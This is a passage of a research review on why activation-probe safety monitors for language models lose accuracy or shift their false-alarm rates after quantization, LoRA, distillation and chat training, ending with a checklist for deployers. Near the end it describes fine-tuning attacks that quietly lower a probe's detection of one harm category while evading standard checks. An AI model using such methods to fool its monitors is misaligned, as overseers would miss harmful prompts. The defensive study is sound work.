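Each task had up to 1,000 labeled prompts, and Duan used 70% of them for training. He took the activations at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt from six layers, ranging from layer 4 to layer 24. For each layer, he trained five probes on different random subsets of the training prompts.

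Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores the weights, and sometimes the activations, at lower precision. The other seven used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and trains a small correction to it, *BA*, the product of two thin matrices. At the rank of 16 that Duan used, the correction to a square matrix with 12.8 million entries has only about 115,000 trainable numbers. He trained three sets of these corrections, called adapters, per model, one for following general instructions, one for refusing unsafe requests and one for removing personal information from text. He tested each adapter both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights, which made six updates. The seventh was QLoRA, which trains the adapter on a model already compressed to 4 bits, and for this he used only the safety data.

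Duan calls each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe a cell. The full design has 2,880 cells, but three kinds of quantization were available only for Qwen, which leaves 2,520. Duan fixed the failure criteria before the full run. A "big drop" means AUROC falls by at least 0.05, and an "operational failure" means it ends below 0.70. A cell counted only if the probe's original AUROC was at least 0.75, and every completed cell met that condition.

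| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Calibrated quantization of weights (Qwen only) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations (Qwen only) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
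| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization caused a big drop in only 16 of 840 cells, or 1.9%. The contrast with LoRA doesn't depend on the 0.05 cutoff. At any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, quantization stays below 7% and every kind of LoRA stays above 35%. Duan suggests that quantization does little harm because its designers try to preserve the model's outputs, which tends to preserve the activations too, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint.

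The fine-tuning results are less precise than the number of cells suggests. All 1,680 cells come from eight training runs, four for each model. Merging an adapter barely changes the computation, so the merged cells nearly duplicate the unmerged ones, and the five probes per layer share most of their training data. Duan's 95% interval for LoRA, 40% to 47%, is too narrow because it treats the cells as independent. When he trained the safety adapter with three different random seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by up to 0.024, more than half the typical drop. This doesn't undermine the contrast with quantization, but another set of adapters could easily give a rate of 30% or 60%.

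QLoRA may also be closer to LoRA than it appears in the table. Its row covers only safety training, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training data. A fair comparison would use only the LoRA safety adapter.

### Which monitors went stale

Privacy probes failed far more often than refusal probes. The figures below cover all twelve updates. The last column gives the separation *d*, roughly estimated from the two medians using the formula from the sketch.

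| Monitor | Median original AUROC | Median change | Big drops | Operational failures | Separation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 28% | 69% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 4% | 88% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 4% | 88% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 0% | 92% |

These rates understate the risk from fine-tuning because a third of the cells come from quantized models, where the probes changed little. Among fine-tuned models alone, privacy probes had a big drop in at least 82% of cells, and refusal probes in at most 12%.

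The conversion shows that part of the spread comes from the AUROC scale, which is compressed near 1. A probe that starts at 0.98 can therefore lose as large a share of its separation as one that starts at 0.95 and still show a smaller drop. Harmfulness and high-stakes probes differed a good deal in their big drops but kept about the same share of their separation. Privacy is the clear outlier on both scales, though its high rate of operational failure also reflects a low starting point. A typical privacy probe has to lose 0.15 to fall below 0.70, compared with 0.29 for a typical refusal probe.

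The compression also hides damage that matters in practice. For the high-stakes probes, median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of positive cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. The second figure is crude because the test set had about 150 low-stakes prompts, so a 1% rate corresponds to only one or two false positives.

Duan offers two explanations for the weakness of the privacy probes. First, the model may represent fine details of the text, such as the presence of a phone number or an address, in directions where activations vary little, which fine-tuning easily disturbs. Second, two of the seven fine-tuned versions had been trained specifically to handle personal information differently. However, the refusal probes remained stable even after safety training, so training a model on the subject a probe monitors doesn't always damage the probe.

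*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) supports the contrast between quantization and fine-tuning but not the stability of refusal probes. Ordinary probes trained on XSTest became clearly stale when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. Quantization alone did not cause a comparable drop in performance. The prompts came from the same test suite as those for Duan's refusal monitor, so a probe that keeps working with one set of adapters may still fail after other fine-tuning, even on the same task.

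### Whether the signal survives

Duan retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, and the new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. For example, if a frozen probe had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a retrained one would typically reach about 0.948. Duan concludes that the information usually survives but moves away from the direction the old probe uses. In terms of the sketch, this looks like rotation rather than loss of signal.

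The result is limited evidence about how the model itself represents harm or privacy. A new probe can succeed by using anything in the activations that predicts the labels, including traces of individual words, which almost any update will leave in place. In an exploratory report that LessWrong's automatic filter rejected, Maruyama and Pace found AUROCs of about 0.9 for harmfulness directions even in a nearly untrained Olmo 3 7B, which can't have learned what harm is. When they reworded the test prompts with different vocabulary, the figure fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. A high recovery rate therefore doesn't establish that the new probe detects the same property as the old one, though the source of the signal may not matter much to someone who only needs a working monitor.

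In a longer training run, retraining the probe recovered less of the lost accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models lists that assign a task to each of several names, followed by distracting text and a question about one name. They trained a probe to identify the correct task from the activation at the end of the question. Over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on a coding reward, the accuracy of a probe trained on the base version of Olmo 3 7B fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so retraining recovered only about half of the loss.

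Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that these numbers don't separate rotation from loss of information, because a linear probe can miss information that is still there. In their second analysis of reinforcement learning on code, the retrained probe showed no clear trend, so the part that retraining could not recover may be small.

### From a base model to its successors

Duan's models were already chat models before he updated them. A larger change happens earlier, when developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Often they then train the model on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO), followed by reinforcement learning.

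Most of the rotation seems to happen in the first of these steps. In Olmo 3, Heidari and colleagues computed the direction that separates test-like prompts from real conversations at every stage of training. The cosine between the base model's direction and the later ones was 0.72 (about 44°) for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 (about 34°) for the 32-billion-parameter model. Between supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the final reasoning model, the cosine was at least 0.998 (less than 4°). A probe trained after supervised fine-tuning would therefore have a good chance of still working after the later stages, although Heidari and colleagues only compared directions and did not test a frozen probe across stages.

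However, a cosine between raw activations can be misleading. Tsatsos (2026) found in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that a few coordinates with very large values dominate it. For one pair of models, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he left out. After he divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, the cosine was stable at about 0.82. Heidari and colleagues did not rescale their activations, so their exact angles may be unreliable.

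Tsatsos trained probes on the XSTest prompts in four base models and applied the frozen probes to two successors of each, where they still performed well. One successor was the developer's chat model. The other was a distilled model that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 samples curated with its stronger reasoning model, R1. The table gives AUROC on types of prompts absent from the probe's training data.

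| Base model | Base model | Distilled, old probe | Distilled, new probe | Chat, old probe | Chat, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The old probe never lost more than 0.011, even though distillation rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 30° to 35° and chat training rotated it by 17° to 34°. After a rotation by an angle θ, a frozen probe should keep a fraction cos θ of the available separation, or 82% to 86% for the distilled models. The old probes kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect their output.

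The stable AUROC also hides two effects that nearly cancel. In Llama-3.1-8B, distillation made the two kinds of prompts easier to separate, so a new probe reached an AUROC of 0.930, up from 0.908. The rotation kept the old probe near its original level. New probes did better than old ones in all eight successors, so an engineer who keeps the old probe loses some accuracy even when its AUROC is stable.

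Tsatsos repeated the test on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, and AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The probes were much weaker on this benchmark to begin with, scoring 0.67 to 0.84, while a text-only classifier scored 0.64. Although AUROC was stable, the probes flagged more harmless prompts that sounded alarming at an unchanged threshold, 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

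Other properties vary in how well they carry over. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared base models from several families with their chat versions. The direction that separates true from false statements was very similar in both, and adding the base model's direction to the chat model's activations changed the chat model's judgments as intended. The refusal direction differed between the two. The chat model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's largely failed in the chat model, presumably because a base model has never learned to refuse. Tsatsos's results don't contradict this, since his probes were trained to detect whether a request is unsafe, not whether the model will refuse it.

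### Old features on new prompts

The sketch shows an update moving whole clouds of points, but fine-tuning may be more selective. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied this by training sparse autoencoders on six base models and then applying them to the corresponding chat models. Each autoencoder described an activation using 100 of its 65,536 features.

The old autoencoders still described the new activations fairly well. Switching from ordinary text to chats raised the share of variance they failed to explain by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2–3% more. But different features were often active in the chat models. Galichin and colleagues examined the tokens whose activations had changed considerably (a cosine similarity below 0.9), which were 13% to 17% of the total, depending on the layer. On these tokens, only 10%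 to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

They call this feature drift, meaning that training mostly changes when existing features become active rather than creating new ones. Their main example is refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful prompts in the base model and made the same list for the chat model. The two lists shared only five features. Removing a direction built from the chat model's list reduced the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's list reduced it only to about 70%.

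With a frozen probe, feature drift looks like a rotation. Harmful prompts activate different features than before, so the direction from the harmless average to the harmful average changes, even though each feature's own direction stays the same. The probe still measures the old features, which may now respond to something else. Part of the difference in the refusal example may come from formatting, because Galichin and colleagues read the chat model's activations at the end of its template but the base model's at a line break, since the base model has no template.

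### Probes carried through pretraining

A base model also changes throughout its training, and some probes keep working through much of it. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Their best design, the submodel probe, is a small transformer that uses activations from every layer. When trained on the Olmo 3 7B checkpoint at step 200,000, it had an AUROC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 at the end of pretraining. For Apertus-8B, the AUROC of a probe trained at step 400,000 fell from 0.781 to 0.743 by the last checkpoint.

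The score of a second design, which adds a LoRA adapter to the model itself, fell from 0.674 to 0.568 over the same period in Olmo. Liu and colleagues argue that such an adapter depends on particular weights and becomes obsolete as they change. A linear probe scored only 0.581 on the checkpoint it was trained on, so its score had little room to fall.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between activations and correct answers stays the same throughout training. A simpler explanation is that the same questions are hard at every checkpoint, so a probe that detects difficulty can work without closely tracking changes in the model. One of their tests suggests this. They added random noise to a checkpoint's weights, which cut its average score from 49.8% to 29.2%. The probe still ranked the questions almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.760, but it predicted an average score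 of 45.6%, missing most of the decline.

The earliest checkpoints seem too early for finding a useful harmfulness direction. Maruyama and Pace found that directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 of Olmo 3 7B worked throughout pretraining but did much worse on the chat models. Directions from about step 80,000 onward worked on both the pretraining checkpoints and the chat models.

### Why the studies disagree

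Small adapters damaged nearly half of Duan's cells, while distillation on 800,000 samples left Tsatsos's probes almost unharmed. The amount of training can't explain this apparent conflict, which probably arises because Duan and Tsatsos measured different things.

The choice of task is one likely reason. Tsatsos trained his probes only on XSTest, which also produced Duan's most stable monitor, and might have reached a different conclusion with a privacy probe. Task can't be the whole explanation, though, because the probes in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* also used XSTest and did go stale.

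Where a probe reads activations may also matter. Duan read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the model begins its answer. Fine-tuning on example answers trains the model to behave differently from that point on, so it may move those activations the most. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of plain text without a template, which could dilute such changes. One of Duan's checks fits this explanation. In 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for those that read the prompt. Testing both positions on the same distilled models would settle the question, but nobody appears to have done so.

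The choice of layer seems to explain less of the difference between Duan's and Tsatsos's results. Duan averaged over six fixed layers, whereas Tsatsos chose the layers that worked best on the base model, which could be more robust. But Tsatsos also tested a simpler probe at every layer of every model, and the largest loss was 0.030. In Duan's experiment, LoRA harmed the probe at most depths, and QLoRA's worst results were in the middle layers.

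A probe's performance hardly changes when training has barely changed the model. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested models that other researchers had trained from the same base models with reinforcement learning alone. These models' activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the originals, and AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. But after the reinforcement learning that Ravulapalli and Chadha studied, a frozen probe's accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The training method alone is therefore a poor predictor of the risk to a probe. Once the activations have changed noticeably, the size of the change doesn't predict the loss in performance well either. Across Tsatsos's eight successor models, larger rotations did not go with larger losses.

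The same training can degrade probes much more on one model than on another. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for true and false statements to unmodified chat models, then trained the models on synthetic documents that describe invented companies and people as real. On Qwen3-14B, the probes' AUROC for telling real entities from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65. On Llama-3.3-70B, it fell only to 0.82. The drop on Qwen was smaller, to 0.75, when the researchers trained the adapter on the base model and then added it to the chat model.

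The Qwen probe may not have been wrong, because the training had changed the model's answers about what is real. For example, the probability it gave that the Tyrell Corporation, a company from *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53%. A probe that follows such a change is working properly, even though its AUROC, measured against the facts, goes down. But the model's answers mostly shifted towards accepting invented entities, while the probe mostly gave lower scores to real ones, from 76% to 60% on average. Some of the drop was therefore probably staleness. An engineer who finds a similar drop should compare the model's answers before and after the update, because retraining the probe would be the wrong response if the model's own judgments have changed.

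## Checking the alarm rate after an update

After a model update, a probe can rank prompts as well as before but raise several times as many false alarms, or hardly any. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful prompts are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.326 then flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 75% of the harmful ones. If an update turns every score *s* into 0.5 + 1.2*s*, the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same, but the false-positive rate at that threshold rises to 6.4%. An update that turns *s* into −0.5 + 0.8*s* lowers the false-positive rate to nearly zero, but the monitor then misses most harmful prompts.

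| | Before | 0.5 + 1.2*s* | −0.5 + 0.8*s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless scores, mean and standard deviation | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 1.2 | −0.5 and 0.8 |
| Harmful scores, mean and standard deviation | 3 and 1 | 4.1 and 1.2 | 1.9 and 0.8 |
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1% | 6.4% | 0.02% |
| Harmful prompts caught | 75% | 93% | 30% |

The rise in detection from 75% to 93% isn't a real gain, because a threshold of 1.52 on the old model would have given the same detection and false alarm rates. The update had the same effect as lowering the threshold, though nobody decided to lower it. In a service with a million harmless prompts a day, it adds about 54,000 false alarms a day.

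In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) demonstrated the effect on artificial scores. A constant shift in the scores left AUROC unchanged but cut accuracy at the old threshold from 0.735 to 0.550, little better than guessing. Weakening the signal relative to the noise did change AUROC, by up to 0.13. Varshney constructed both changes, so the results don't show how often real updates cause shifts that AUROC misses.

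### Sixteen public updates

Shire and Kim measured how often a model update changes a probe's alarm rate. They used 16 pairs of public models with up to 9 billion parameters, each pair being a model and its successor. For each pair, they trained a linear probe on the old model's activations for 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, using the layer where the probe best ranked held-out harmful prompts above harmless ones. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the new model. Because the threshold depends on which harmless prompts are used to set it, they split the prompts into one group for setting the threshold and another for testing it, repeated this 1,000 times, and averaged the results.

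The study had two phases, which differ in more than the kind of update:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Six from a base model to its chat model, one from a base model to a newer base model | Four from a chat model to a newer one, five single steps of post-training |
| Choice of updates | No written rule | A rule fixed before any evaluation scores existed |
| Prompt format | Raw text for both models | Each model's chat template (raw text for the one base model) |
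| Tokens averaged | All | The user's message only |
| Harmless prompts that set the threshold | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Source of prompts | Aegis 2.0, and WildGuardMix for two updates | WildGuardMix |

Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix are public collections of labeled prompts. Testing two updates on both collections brings the total to 18 cases. In the table below, the ratio is the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it. "Caught" is the percentage of harmful prompts flagged at the 1% threshold.

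| Update | Ratio, 1% target | Ratio, 5% target | Caught before | Caught after | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phase 1** | | | | | |
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat (Aegis) | 17.38 | 5.17 | 39.6 | 79.1 | −0.006 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat (WildGuardMix) | 9.52 | 3.48 | 71.3 | 89.4 | −0.004 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.78 | 2.96 | 41.3 | 68.1 | +0.001 |
| Llama 3 8B, base to chat (Aegis) | 2.40 | 1.78 | 42.0 | 54.1 | +0.005 |
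| Llama 3 8B, base to chat (WildGuardMix) | 2.08 | 1.56 | 69.6 | 79.8 | +0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base to chat | 2.15 | 1.83 | 41.1 | 53.5 | +0.004 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.58 | 1.23 | 37.1 | 42.7 | +0.004 |
| Olmo 2 7B, base to chat | 3.15 | 2.11 | 38.0 | 57.0 | +0.004 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, base models | 3.22 | 1.80 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 0.000 |
| **Phase 2** | | | | | |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2, chat models | 0.06 | 0.11 | 73.8 | 36.5 | −0.004 |
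| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, chat models | 2.25 | 1.64 | 77.3 | 83.9 | −0.001 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, chat models | 1.03 | 0.70 | 74.3 | 69.7 | −0.004 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 | 1.18 | 73.2 | 74.1 | −0.001 |
| Olmo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.87 | 3.70 | 71.0 | 89.8 | +0.003 |
| Olmo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 1.05 | 1.01 | 82.9 | 83.7 | 0.000 |
| Olmo 2 7B, DPO to final model | 1.06 | 1.05 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 0.000 |
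| Tulu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 0.78 | 0.63 | 82.5 | 77.8 | −0.001 |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO to final model | 0.91 | 0.90 | 82.8 | 81.4 | 0.000 |

At the 1% target, eight of the nine Phase 1 cases failed closed, meaning the false-positive rate at least doubled. In Phase 2, two failed closed and one failed open. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, for Mistral on Aegis. The ratio for that case is 17.38 instead of 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from the 1,000 divisions. Four of the ten cases that failed closed are less clear-cut, because the range covering 95% of the divisions includes ratios below 2.

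In all ten, the probe also caught more harmful prompts than before, as it did after the upward shift in the worked example. Only the update from Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2 failed open. Detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, and the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its former level. Someone who tracked only the number of alarms might mistake the drop in alarms for an improvement.

AUROC barely reflects any of this, changing by at most 0.0058 in the 18 cases. None of the cases had a big drop or an operational failure by Duan's criteria. A small neural network trained on the same activations also failed closed in seven of the nine Phase 1 cases, so the problem isn't limited to linear probes.

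### Templates, token positions and layers

The table shows more damage from turning a base model into a chat model than from later updates, but Shire and Kim don't attribute this gap to the kind of update, because the two phases also used different prompt formats and averaged different tokens. They cite an anonymous conference submission that followed thresholds through the post-training of Olmo 3 7B and Apertus-8B and found that updates to an already post-trained model moved the thresholds less, which makes it more likely that the kind of update explains part of the gap.

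Template changes also complicate the Phase 2 results. Llama 3.1's template adds a default system prompt that Llama 3's does not have, Qwen2.5's default system prompt differs from Qwen2's, and Olmo 2 went from raw text to a chat template. Both Phase 2 updates that failed closed are among these three, so the new templates could have caused some or all of the extra alarms. A template change can't explain the failure on Mistral, where the text stayed the same, but that release also changed how the model encodes token positions and how far back its attention reaches.

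For a deployer, the cause matters less than the total effect, because the new model usually arrives with its new template. But the effect also depends on which tokens the probe reads. Shire and Kim repeated Phase 2 with probes that read only the last position of the template:

| Update that changed the text | Ratio, average over the user's message | Ratio, last position of the template |
|---|---|---|
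| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, chat models | 2.25 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, chat models | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| Olmo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.87 | 0.53 |

The same Llama update doubled the false alarms of one monitor and halved those of the other. With probes at the last token position, no Phase 2 update failed closed and three failed open (Llama and Qwen, both in the table, and Mistral, as before). Shire and Kim chose the layer and regularization strength again for these probes, so the token position may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, a reassuring result from one monitor is weak evidence about another monitor on the same model.

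The ratio also depends on the layer. At the worst layer, it ranged from 3.3 to 53.9 across the nine Phase 1 cases. For an additional update between two Mistral base models, the false-positive rate hardly changed at the chosen layer (a ratio of 1.01) but nearly tripled at another.

Changing the hardware, by contrast, had almost no effect on the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral weights on two types of GPU. Individual activations differed by up to 0.156, but the rate changed by no more than 0.3% of its value at any layer.

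### General and safety fine-tuning

Shire and Kim compared kinds of training, with everything else held constant, by fine-tuning Mistral 7B v0.1 with LoRA on three public datasets. Alpaca contains general instructions, while HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF contain examples meant to make a model safer. After 25 training steps, or about 400 examples, the false-positive rate was typically off from its 1% target by a factor of 1.6 with Alpaca, 10 with PKU-SafeRLHF and 14 with HH-harmless, averaged over layers.

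The direction in which the activations moved may explain this. At layer 12, the average harmless activation moved 29 units with Alpaca and 51 with PKU-SafeRLHF, where a unit is one standard deviation of a coordinate. Both shifts were nearly at right angles to the probe's direction, with cosines of −0.001 and 0.041. The movement along the probe's direction, which is the length times the cosine, was about −0.04 units for Alpaca and 2.1 for PKU-SafeRLHF. The safety training therefore moved the activations less than twice as far overall, but about fifty times as far along the probe's direction. Shire and Kim interpret this as harmless prompts moving towards the harmful side, though they haven't shown that it is the cause.

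The errors were largest after 25 training steps for all three datasets and smaller after 100 and 400, although Shire and Kim had predicted that they would grow with more training. A small fine-tune therefore needs checking as much as a large one. The evidence is limited to one model and one training run per dataset, and some HH-harmless conversations contained prompts from the test set. PKU-SafeRLHF had no such overlap, so its comparison with Alpaca is more reliable.

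### Estimating the new alarm rate

Most of the change in the false-positive rate comes from two numbers, the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores. Shire and Kim's two-moment model takes each old score *s* and moves it to where it would be if the update had only shifted and stretched the distribution:

s̃ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) σ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. Under this model, the new false-positive rate is the share of the moved scores that reach the threshold. The scores don't need to be normally distributed, because moving them preserves the shape of their distribution.

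In Phase 2, Shire and Kim tested the model at seven layers for each of the nine updates. Its estimate of the change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of these 63 cases. Many of the cases were easy because the rate had barely changed. Among the 22 cases where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model's estimate was that close in 17. A version that included only the shift in the mean was that close in 9, so the change in spread matters too.

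The two-moment model explains a change after the fact, because it uses the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it calculates. For a check that a deployer could run, Shire and Kim use only the stored harmless prompts that set the threshold. The estimated-rate check runs them through the new model and compares the tails of two normal distributions:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

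*T* is the frozen threshold and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so the numerator estimates the false-positive rate after the update and the denominator estimates the rate before it. In the worked example, *G* is 0.064/0.010, or 6.4. The check raises a flag if *G* is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Shire and Kim tested this check on 156 combinations of layer, update and dataset from Phase 1, and compared it with other checks. They counted a layer as damaged if its false-positive rate on other harmless prompts at least doubled or fell by at least half.

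| Check | Damaged layers flagged | Undamaged layers cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's AUROC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts over the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects any difference between two distributions by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative curves. With 1,000 scores from each model, a shift of 0.16 standard deviations reaches the usual 5% significance level. If the scores are normal, that shift raises a 1% false-positive rate only to about 1.5%. The test therefore flags nearly half of the updates that did no serious damage.

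With 1,000 stored prompts, counting alarms works about as well as the formula. But at a target alarm rate of 1%, those prompts produce only about ten alarms before the update, so the count is noisy. The formula uses every score, and with 200 prompts it separated damaged from undamaged layers better than counting did.

The drawback of the formula is that it assumes a normal tail. When Shire and Kim artificially moved all scores up or down, it still flagged 95.1% of damaging changes but cleared only 56.8% of the others, and most of its false flags came from downward moves. In eight of the nine Phase 1 cases, the highest harmless scores were more extreme than a normal distribution would allow, which may be part of the reason. (Their full version of this explanation failed one of its four tests.)

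About two thirds of the layers in this test were damaged. If only one update in ten caused damage, half of the estimated-rate check's flags would be false. That is tolerable because a flag only leads to more measurement.

### Why similar activations are not enough

An engineer without stored prompts or scores can't rely on published comparisons of the two models' activations to tell whether the false-positive rate has changed. In the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 base models, centered kernel alignment was at least 0.993 at every layer, but the false-positive rate more than tripled. For the Mistral update with the largest rise in false positives, the lowest alignment at any layer was 0.918. The angles that Tsatsos measured between models' safety directions were no better a guide to the false-positive rate.

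A cosine between two such directions is hard to interpret even as a measure of similarity. Each direction is an estimate from a limited number of prompts, so two estimates from the same model will differ. Varshney gives the expected cosine when an engineer splits the prompts in half and computes the direction on each half:

E[cos] ≈ 1/(1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

Here *n* is the number of prompts per class, *d* is the number of coordinates, and ρ is the distance between the class averages divided by the typical standard deviation of one coordinate. In a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, *d* was 1,536 and ρ was about 61 at the layer with the clearest separation. With 89 prompts per class, κ is 218 and the expected cosine is 0.982, even though the model has not changed.

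Varshney then compressed this model to 4 bits, and the cosine between the original and compressed models' directions was 0.965. Within the compressed model, directions computed from the two halves of the prompts agreed more closely, at 0.980, so the direction had probably rotated. At 8 bits the cosine with the original direction was 0.9999, and Varshney detected no movement. These cosines don't measure the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold.

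### The choice of target rate

An update usually changes the false-positive rate proportionally more when the threshold flags fewer harmless prompts. In the worked example, the upward shift multiplies a 5% false-positive rate by 3.4, a 1% rate by 6.4 and a 0.1% rate by 15.5. A stricter threshold sits further out in the tail, where a small shift changes the rate by a larger proportion.

Shire and Kim's results follow this pattern. Ten of the 18 cases failed closed at a 1% target, and five did at a 5% target. The five that no longer failed closed had ratios between 2.1 and 3.2 at the 1% target and between 1.6 and 1.8 at the 5% target, so their change in classification was mostly due to an arbitrary cutoff.

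The false alarm rate can rise by more percentage points when the target is looser. In the worked example, the 5% rate rises by 12 percentage points and the 1% rate by 5.4. In the worst real case, a monitor meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts would flag about a quarter of them. Shire and Kim also tested whether the frozen threshold missed its target by clearly more than it had on the old model. It did for two of the seven Phase 1 updates at the 1% target, and for six at the 5% target. Thresholds at 5% are less noisy, which makes a change easier to detect, but that doesn't fully explain the difference.

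### Changes that a stable false-positive rate can hide

An overall false-positive rate can stay near its target while some harmless prompts get flagged far more often. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the rate on WildGuardMix rose by a factor of only 1.17, while the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts. From Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, the factors were 1.03 and 2.4. Both rates rose much more after Olmo 2's first post-training step, which also introduced the template, by factors of 5.9 and 10.4.

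Detection can also fall while the overall false-positive rate stays almost the same. The update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 reduced the share of harmful prompts caught from 74.3% to 69.7%. An engineer who checked only the overall false-positive rate on WildGuardMix would have missed this drop.

Larger losses can go unnoticed if they affect only one kind of misuse. Suppose that in the worked example, one category makes up 5% of harmful prompts, and an update lowers its average score from 3 to 2. Detection in that category falls from 75% to 37%, but overall detection falls by only 1.9 percentage points and AUROC by 0.003. The false-positive rate doesn't change.

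Shire and Kim showed that someone who controls an update can deliberately cause such a loss. They fine-tuned 30 versions of a Mistral chat model to give lower scores to one of three categories of harm while otherwise staying close to a normal update. In every version, the overall false-positive rate stayed within a factor of 1.5 of the normal update's, and AUROC fell by less than 0.05. For one category, three of the five strongest attacks reduced detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering the AUROC criteria or the estimated-rate check, and without unusual changes in the model's general behavior.

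Shire and Kim exposed these attacks by holding back 47 to 99 labeled harmful prompts per category and measuring how many the probe still caught. This check flagged all eight of the strongest attacks that had cut detection by at least 10 points, including the three that the other checks missed. It raised no false alarms in 603 tests on normal updates, but only because they had set its cutoff to avoid them. They also designed the check after seeing the attacks, and no attacker tried to get around it. Its estimates of the drop in detection were rough, with five of nine within a factor of 1.5 of the actual drop.

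### A check list

An engineer can run most of these checks before the new model receives any live traffic:

1. Prepare the stored prompts exactly as the new release will receive them, including its template and default system prompt. Confirm that the monitor still reads the intended layer and tokens. If the template has changed, run the new model with the old template too, to see how much of any change comes from the template.
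2. Run the harmless prompts through the new model with the frozen probe, and count how many reach the threshold now in use. With 1,000 prompts, a 1% target and a cutoff of 15 alarms, the check would miss a doubled rate about one time in ten, and would raise a flag about one time in twelve when nothing had changed. With 5,000 prompts and a cutoff of 75, both errors happen less than 1% of the time.
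3. Calculate *G* from the same scores. It is most useful when there are only a few hundred prompts. If it disagrees with the count, plot the scores near the threshold or test more prompts.
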